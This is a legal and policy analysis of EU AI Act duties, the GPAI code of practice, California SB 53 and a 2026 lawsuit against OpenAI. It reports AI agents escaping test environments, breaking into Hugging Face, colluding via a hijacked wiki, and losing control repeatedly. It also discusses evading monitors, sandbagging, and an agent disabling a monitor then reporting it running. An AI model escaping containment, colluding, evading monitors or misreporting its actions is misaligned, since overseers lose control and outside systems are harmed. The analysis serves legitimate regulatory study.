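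For other systems, somebody still has to decide what makes oversight effective. A tester could plant 50 wrong recommendations among 1,000 and count how many the recruiters reject. If they catch 20, they have missed 60% of the errors. A technical standard could prescribe this test, which would give a court better evidence than the Amsterdam judges had about Uber's review team in Kraków. But the standards body or the court would still have to decide whether catching 20 out of 50 is enough.

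### Article 86: a right to explanation when a person makes the decision

Article 86 lets a job applicant demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. Articles 13 and 14 help her only indirectly, because they don't entitle her to ask for anything.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions covered** | At least those made solely by automated processing | Those based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides |
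| **Effect on the person** | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| **Who explains** | The controller, which can be a scoring agency | The deployer |
| **What they explain** | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role in the decision-making procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

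Article 86 adds most to the GDPR when a human is involved in the decision. If a recruiter looks at the score of 71 and then rejects the applicant, the applicant has no right to an explanation of the software under the Amsterdam court's narrow reading of the GDPR. Article 86 gives her that right if the recruiter based the decision on the score. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so an applicant rejected by software alone would presumably still rely on the GDPR and on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

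She may get less detail under Article 86, however. The "main elements" of a decision need not include how the software arrived at 71, and the employer may not know, because it relies on the manual the provider supplies under Article 13. If the manual lacks detail, the explanation probably will too. A breach of Article 86 may also cost the employer little, because it is not among the infringements for which the Act sets maximum fines, and the Act leaves other penalties to the member states.

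### Why the technical standards were late

Legislators expected technical standards to supply the detail for Articles 13 and 14. Under Article 40, a provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to conform. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten subjects, including transparency and human oversight, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

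This is partly because the Commission made its request a year before legislators finished the Act, so the committees started writing requirements for a law that was still changing. Experts from many countries also had to reach consensus. They could not simply adopt existing international standards, because many of these help an organisation manage risks to itself, while the Act protects the people a product affects. And they had no agreed way to measure concepts such as effective oversight.

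Bertuzzi reported in September 2025 that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, opposed a delay but stressed that standards had to be ready (*EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*). The Commission was already considering a way to "stop the clock". In November it proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards or other support were available, and by final dates at the latest. The Parliament and the Council kept the final dates but dropped the link to standards.

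| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan. But if the committees are late again, providers of recruitment software will have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 from December 2027 without an approved way of doing so. Each provider would then have to pay for its own legal interpretation, the cost that Kaplow expected from vague commands.

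### Should private committees decide questions of rights?

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies. Companies can afford to send staff to the associations' committees for years, while charities and trade unions often cannot. This imbalance matters because some of the committees' choices affect people's rights, though it matters little for others, such as the format of log files.

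Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified by the employer's criteria. Software that makes no mistakes selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To select 40% of each group, it would have to reject 10 qualified men and accept 10 unqualified women. The error-free selection passes a technical standard that measures fairness by error rates but fails one that measures it by selection rates. A committee that picks one of these measures takes a position on what equality requires, and a court may later disagree.

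The public has some protection because the Commission checks a standard before publishing a reference to it in the Official Journal. Providers can also comply without following the standard. If standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41. The standards are also easier for people to read since *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the Court of Justice held that technical standards with this legal effect are part of EU law and that the Commission had been wrong to refuse access to four of them on toy safety.

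These safeguards work only if someone at the Commission notices that the choice of metric affects people's rights and is willing to overrule the committee after waiting years for its work. The objection is therefore strong for fairness and human oversight. A sensible response would be for committees to standardise how companies measure fairness and oversight, and for legislators or the Commission to decide which results are acceptable.

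### From Recital 110 to the code of practice

General-purpose models followed a different route. Recital 110 mentions alignment with human intent but, as a recital, imposes no duties. Article 55 does, and it never mentions alignment. It applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and requires their providers to:

1. evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
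2. assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
3. report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
4. protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks

The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, connects the recital to the article. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists misalignment with human intent or values as one possible cause.

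Misalignment appears again in the chapter's list of *propensities*, which are a model's tendencies as distinct from its capabilities. The list also includes lawlessness, resistance to goal changes and collusion with other AI systems. The vague phrase in Recital 110 thus became one of the listed items a company must consider.

### What a signatory must do about loss of control

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework that describes how it will assess and limit risk. For each covered model, it then has to:

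1. describe how the model could escape human control
2. test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be
3. compare the result with risk levels that it has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin
4. add safeguards, or hold back or restrict the model, if the risk is unacceptable
5. send the AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model and explains how the company intends it to behave
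6. keep monitoring the model after release, and report serious incidents

In the fifth step, the company states what it intends the model to do. An inspector can compare the model's behaviour with the company's statement of principles, but the code does not specify what those principles should be.

The code requires less on propensities than the list suggests. A signatory must consider them as sources of risk, but it has some freedom to choose whether to test capabilities, propensities or effects. It must define its risk levels by capabilities and may add propensities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how the company applies the code, has three risk levels for loss of control.

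| Level | What the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, but not as well as an expert. It deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. | Subtly underperforms when told to |
| 2 | Match an expert on long tasks, and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning | Inserts a software flaw that survives expert review |
| 3 | Outperform the best experts and work alone for long periods. Monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control. | Gains resources despite active countermeasures |

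These levels mostly measure whether a model could escape control if it tried. Suppose model A evades a monitor in 90% of attempts when testers tell it to, but never tries on its own in 10,000 ordinary tasks. Model B succeeds in only 30% of attempts but tries on its own in 20 of the 10,000 tasks, so about 6 of those attempts would succeed. OpenAI's levels would probably rank A as more dangerous, although only B has shown a sign of misalignment.

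Relying on capabilities still makes sense because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so A's clean record might not last after release. A model also has more difficulty appearing incapable when testers are pushing it to succeed, though some models can deliberately underperform. A cautious company would consider both kinds of evidence, which the code allows but does not require.

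The code also requires risk levels to be measurable. OpenAI's second level depends on whether a model can "reliably" evade detection, but its framework doesn't define "reliably" as a percentage. OpenAI calls the levels exploratory, except for those on AI self-improvement. That label fairly reflects the state of the science, but an inspector would struggle to prove that a model had reached level 2 if OpenAI disagreed.

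No measure in the code requires interpretability. A signatory could analyse a model's internal computation as one way of evaluating it, and testers must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal numerical values where appropriate. But a signatory that tests only behaviour can comply. Interpretability could become necessary without an amendment, because evaluations must be at least state of the art. If studying a model's internals became a normal way to detect deception, a signatory that never did so would find it hard to claim it met this standard.

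### What signing is worth, and who declined

Article 55 gives the presumption of conformity only to providers that meet European technical standards, not to those that sign the code. Until there is such a standard, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

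OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice in the summer of 2025. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. A company that expects to dispute the meaning of Article 55 may prefer not to sign, because signing would make it awkward to challenge the code's interpretation later.

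### Commitment 8: turning one clause into a checklist

Commitment 8 of the code covers responsibility for systemic risk within a company. It requires signatories to define and allocate four responsibilities (Measure 8.1), give the people who hold them enough resources (Measure 8.2), and promote a "healthy risk culture" (Measure 8.3). A company could publish an organisation chart and claim that it meets all three measures.

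The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret the commitment and what companies should do first. It uses the three usual methods of interpreting a statute, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose. It also applies the principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (that a provision should have a practical effect). After comparing the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, it sets priorities for each measure and gives a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

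Suppose a company makes its head of research responsible for both managing the risk of losing control of a model and monitoring how well she manages it. The word "allocate" might permit this, since she has been given both jobs. But the surrounding text treats them as separate responsibilities, and a monitor is meant to notice when a manager accepts too much risk. Together, the three methods give an inspector something specific to check, namely whether two different people hold the jobs. The last column of the table gives similar hypothetical checks for all four.

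| Responsibility | What it involves | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company handles systemic risk | Minutes show that a board committee discussed the model before release |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks from particular models | A named executive signed the decision to accept the risk |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the risk owners and checking their work | Someone who does not run research or products reported on it |
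| Risk assurance | Telling the board whether the process works | Auditors examined the process in the past year |

Clear responsibility is useful because after an accident nobody can say that the decision belonged to another department. But a company could pass all four checks with a badly misaligned model. The method worked well here because other industries had already learned how to divide responsibility for risk. A lawyer who interpreted "misalignment with human intent" in the same three ways would have little trouble finding its purpose, but would have no comparable practice on which to base a checklist. The report is guidance, so a court could reject its interpretation.

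### The AI Office's first enforcement steps

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks that providers must address, and refers to recent public concern about AI acting outside human control.

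The concern came from incidents that summer in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. On 31 July, two days before the Commission gained its powers, officials said they were in talks with both companies. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public. But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

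The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", and companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes three main subjects: how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

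Running a model in a sealed environment addresses alignment only indirectly. It limits what a misaligned model can do but doesn't bring the model's goals into line with its developer's. It is still a sensible place for a regulator to start, because an inspector can examine a network connection much more easily than a model's goals.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the office wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether any victims were based in the EU. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

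The office has few people for this work. Virkkunen told the Parliament that the office employed more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Next Web counted 36 in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. In May, five members of the Parliament warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

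Outsiders can make up for some of this. The Commission has opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the Commission an alert, which lets the Commission request documents or evaluate a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor advanced models.

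### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The agents that broke into other companies did so during tests, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model is "placed on the market". Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model it never released.

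The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this view because it includes risks that come from a model's development. That inclusion would be hard to explain if testing before release never counted.

A company could reply that the two provisions are consistent, because it must consider risks from development once it puts a model on the market, but the Act does not cover a model it never sells. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market, and that there is no clear consensus about unreleased models.

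The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents reached real companies, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic planned a trial on them, so the accidental escape fits this definition badly and the Commission would have difficulty relying on it.

The Commission's case is strongest for models that the company had already released, because testing them no longer happens before they reach the market. It is also fairly strong for models released later, since their providers had to assess the risks of development. For a model that never leaves the laboratory, the companies' reading of the text is better. This is unfortunate because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months, and loss of control can begin during that use.

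Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would then not have to prove that the escape itself was illegal. Investigators would ask whether the company had foreseen that an agent might leave its test environment and what it had done to prevent this. The company should be able to answer both questions from its own records.

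Timing is another problem for a fine, because the incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose penalties for breaching it. A company could object to being punished for that period. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued after that date, such as a missing report. Soares writes that it has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

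A market restriction may also achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggested that regulators specify other measures they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

### The German wiki: misalignment or a security incident?

In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki. Over two months they wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters had reported the day before that the company's leadership had known for weeks.

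The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had treated the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already described publicly. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. The difference matters because the code of practice sets deadlines for reporting particular kinds of harm, counted from when the company becomes aware of them.

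| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Misaligned behaviour with none of these results | None |

If the agents bypassed a login to post on the wiki, OpenAI might have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But if anyone could edit the site, it is hard to call the agents' posts a breach. Nothing was stolen, and 18,000 posts on an abandoned website are probably not serious harm to property, so the reporting deadlines would not apply in that case.

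OpenAI would still have had duties under Article 55. Agents that set up their own message channel may be colluding, and collusion is one of the propensities the code lists. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has good reason to think that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. But the company makes that judgement itself and could take weeks to do so without missing a deadline.

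OpenAI cannot escape a duty by choosing a label, since a court would look at what the agents did, but the label influences who handles the case first. A security team expects to notify people outside the company quickly, while researchers may want to understand the behaviour and publish it later. Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff classify and investigate a possible incident, then decide whether the law requires a report. If they start from the wrong category, the reporting deadline may pass before anyone checks.

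OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what the company would do next. He would not say when the report had arrived, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly which duty it was meant to satisfy, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late.

The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that watches its agents poorly may discover one months later and still report it on time. The code requires monitoring after release, so the AI Office could treat a late discovery as a separate failure. The office would need to show that better monitoring would have found the wiki, and that would be easier because outsiders found it.

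According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI said that neither it nor other AI developers had "a clear standard for how to report misalignment". The complaint overlooks the code of practice OpenAI had signed, but it is fair for misalignment that causes no measurable harm. On 16 September the company published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on concerning behaviour from the previous six months. If the AI Office borrows the framework's categories when it next revises its guidance, a developer will have supplied much of the legal meaning of a reportable misalignment incident, as American employers once did for discrimination law.

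## California: company safety frameworks made binding, and the suit against OpenAI

California lets AI companies write many of their own legal obligations. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, much like those that signatories of the EU's code of practice must write. A company that violates its framework breaks the law. In November 2026 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from its tests, but the title page of the complaint cites two older and much broader laws instead of SB 53.

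### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill more ambitious than SB 53 in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law.

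The main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The database AGORA reproduces the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under its text, such a company must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results
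- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework

The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. SB 53 expressly covers internal use, but it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to models that are never released.

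SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds. Suppose one developer adds safeguards once a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network, while another waits until a model can black out a region. Both obey the law if they publish their thresholds and act on them. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. So it could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change three weeks later.

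These frameworks are legally binding, though some people have described them as voluntary. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer "shall" write a framework and comply with it, but the company chooses most of what it promises. A second analysis by the California State Assembly describes a proposed amendment that would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, but the final law has no such requirement.

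### Behaviour instead of alignment

SB 53 never uses the word "alignment". Its drafters instead listed things a model might do.

| Behaviour | What it counts as | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | A source of catastrophic risk | There is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage |
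| Carrying out a cyberattack, or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight | A source of catastrophic risk | The same |
| Escaping control | A critical safety incident | Someone dies or suffers bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | A critical safety incident | It happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

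Under this approach, nobody has to decide whose intentions a model should follow, which is the hardest part of defining alignment. It also borrows from criminal law, where courts have spent centuries working out what counts as theft or extortion. But theft requires a certain intent, so a judge would have to decide what state of mind to imagine for a human who did what the model did.

The list covers only a small part of misalignment. A model that flatters its users or secretly does poor work may be badly misaligned, but SB 53 doesn't apply unless the behaviour creates a catastrophic risk. The harm must also come from a single incident, so eighty break-ins that each cause $20 million in damage would not meet the threshold, even though they total $1.6 billion.

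The last row of the table comes closest to what alignment researchers worry about and is the hardest to apply. Suppose a coding agent switches off a monitor during routine work and then reports that the monitor is running. The agent has deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring outside any test for such behavior, but the company must still decide whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If it thinks the yearly risk has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the risk has doubled but remains tiny, and the law sets no numerical threshold. Since the company makes the estimate, it can often honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

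### Penalties and the good-faith exception

A large developer that breaks its framework, misses a report or makes a prohibited statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For the smallest company that the framework duty covers, with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be at least 15 times as large for the same company.

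SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If a company runs a model for 60 days without a promised safeguard, a court could count one violation or 60, making the maximum penalty either $1 million or $60 million.

Legislators also added a narrow good-faith exception. It protects a false or misleading statement only if the company made it in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, and it does not excuse a breach of the framework itself. Suppose a company promises to test every model for hacking ability and announces that it has done so, but an engineer had mistakenly marked a skipped test as complete. The company may escape a penalty for the announcement because it had good reason to believe its records, but it could still be penalized for skipping the test.

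Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so an outside group that notices a breach cannot take the company to court for them. The state depends heavily on insiders for evidence, and SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: the first dispute

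OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by how much harm they could do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of violating the framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) described both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

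The disputed clause concerns safeguards meant to stop a misaligned model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it has High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It had given this explanation in the safety report it published with the model. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

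| Model | Safeguards required on the Midas Project's reading? | On OpenAI's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| High cybersecurity capability only | Yes | No |

OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in the second row, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and on the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

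A proxy test can leave open whether a model has a capability. Suppose a tester gives a model tasks that would each take a skilled engineer eight hours, and it completes 45% of them. The model has long-range autonomy if that means finishing a substantial share of such tasks, but not if it means finishing most of them. A company that chooses the threshold after seeing the result can therefore decide whether the model counts as having the capability.

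The Midas Project pointed out that an older and less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion but does not refute it, because even the most autonomous model available can fail to stay on task after a few hours.

The meaning of one disputed clause therefore largely determines what the state would have to prove. On the Midas Project's reading, an investigator needs to know only the model's cybersecurity rating and whether the safeguards existed. OpenAI's reading would also require the state to show that the model had an ability nobody can reliably measure. The Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

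### Reading a text written by the company it binds

Here the accused company wrote the disputed words, whereas judges interpreting a statute usually don't ask the accused what it means. In a similar situation in contract law, California courts read an uncertain contract against the party that caused the uncertainty if other methods of interpretation don't resolve it. For example, an insurer that writes an unclear exclusion into a policy usually has to pay the claim.

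The reason for the rule also applies to a safety framework, even though a framework is not a contract with the public. OpenAI could easily have added three words to its framework, while readers outside the company had no say in the wording. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret the statute liberally in line with its purposes, one of which is transparency. The public learns little from a framework if its author can decide what a safeguard means on the day a model comes out.

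OpenAI's best answer would be that SB 53 imposes penalties, and courts are reluctant to penalise anyone under unclear words. But the fair notice principle protects people from commands they could not have understood, and OpenAI would struggle to claim that it could not understand a document it wrote itself. A broader attack on the statute also looks difficult. The AI company xAI challenged a different California law, on disclosing training data, arguing partly that it was too vague (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026). In March a federal judge refused to suspend that law during the case, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

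A court might also look at what OpenAI thought the clause meant before it had a model to release. Emails from the drafting of the framework would be better evidence than an explanation published at launch, when the company already had a reason to prefer the narrower reading. If those emails mentioned autonomy, OpenAI's position would be much stronger. Without such emails, its concession that the text was ambiguous probably helps the state more than the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

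A ruling against OpenAI would give other developers a reason to write more clearly, but also to promise less. A company can replace "we will apply these safeguards" with "we may apply these safeguards" and still publish a framework that covers all ten subjects. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the clause before the release.

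### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

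Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. In August, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

After the attack, it mattered whether the models had reached "Critical", the top level of the Preparedness Framework. Under the version OpenAI published in April 2025, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. If the July models were only at High, OpenAI could argue that it did not yet need the release safeguards. If they were at Critical, it already needed safeguards during development, and lacking them would breach the framework.

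Under that version, a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The first description fits the July attack poorly, because a break-in at one platform is little evidence that the model could attack many systems. The second fits better, because the agents planned a long attack on a real company with nobody directing them. OpenAI could still dispute whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the agents' methods were new.

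An attack is also evidence that the model already had the ability to carry it out. OpenAI might not have known in June that its models could do this, and a framework can reasonably tie safeguards to what a company's assessments have found. But a company that tests a model's hacking skills to learn whether the model is dangerous should assume during the test that it might be.

### What the Attorney General alleges

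Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these allegations, none of which a court has yet tested:

- OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, but left out or removed safeguards while training and testing them.
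- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems.
- It misled customers and the public by claiming that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies.
- It withheld information from investigators.

The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint adds that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The number is alarming, but it doesn't measure severity, because an agent that briefly reaches a blocked website and a group of agents that break into a company could each count as one incident. If OpenAI gave investigators as few details as the complaint alleges, the state may not yet know how many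 of the incidents were serious.

Most of these allegations concern OpenAI's conduct rather than the models' aims. The state treats unpredictable behaviour as a known hazard and asks whether the company contained and monitored it properly. A court can answer that without defining alignment, by examining network settings, unread alerts and the dates when managers learned of earlier escapes. Because the state considers the hazard known, its complaint also disputes the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

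### Why the complaint cites older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision of the state's Civil Code. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second lets the state act against interference with a community's shared rights, such as polluting a river.

The state could still use SB 53 in the case. California courts let a plaintiff use a breach of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and SB 53 states that it does not limit remedies under existing law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies also resembles a breach of SB 53. But SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, not every internal policy, so the state would have to show that the broken promise was in the framework itself. If the promise was unclear, the state would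 face the same argument as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

The duty to report incidents does not clearly cover the July attack either. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the losses appear to have been far below $1 billion. The state could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls. OpenAI might reply that the agents exploited a flaw in the test environment without deceiving anyone, or that the incident happened during a test of hacking. The second reply is weaker, because the exception for tests covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking is not necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer.

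The two older laws avoid most of these problems. A statement about secure testing can be misleading under the Unfair Competition Law even if it doesn't concern a catastrophe. Both laws also provide remedies beyond a fine.

| | SB 53 | The suit of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| **Court orders** | None mentioned in the penalty section | Stop the unlawful practices and remove the nuisance |
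| **Other money** | None mentioned | Return of improperly obtained money, and surrender of profits |

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and equitable relief, meaning court orders and the return of money.

The total penalty depends mostly on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation by both defendants, the total is 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If the judge counts each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation, one million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. Judges have considerable discretion over the count, so neither figure is a prediction.

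Relying on general law probably improves California's chances, but the case may do little to clarify SB 53, because the court could find that OpenAI misled its customers without deciding what it means to "comply with" a safety framework. Florida also relied on general law when it sued OpenAI in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance.

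### OpenAI's reply and what a judge could order

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri called the incidents "misalignment" and said the company took it seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and companies have known for decades how to isolate a computer from the internet. It does not demand that OpenAI solve alignment. Calling the incidents misalignment helps OpenAI because it makes them sound like an unsolved scientific problem, and nobody can fairly blame a company for failing to solve one.

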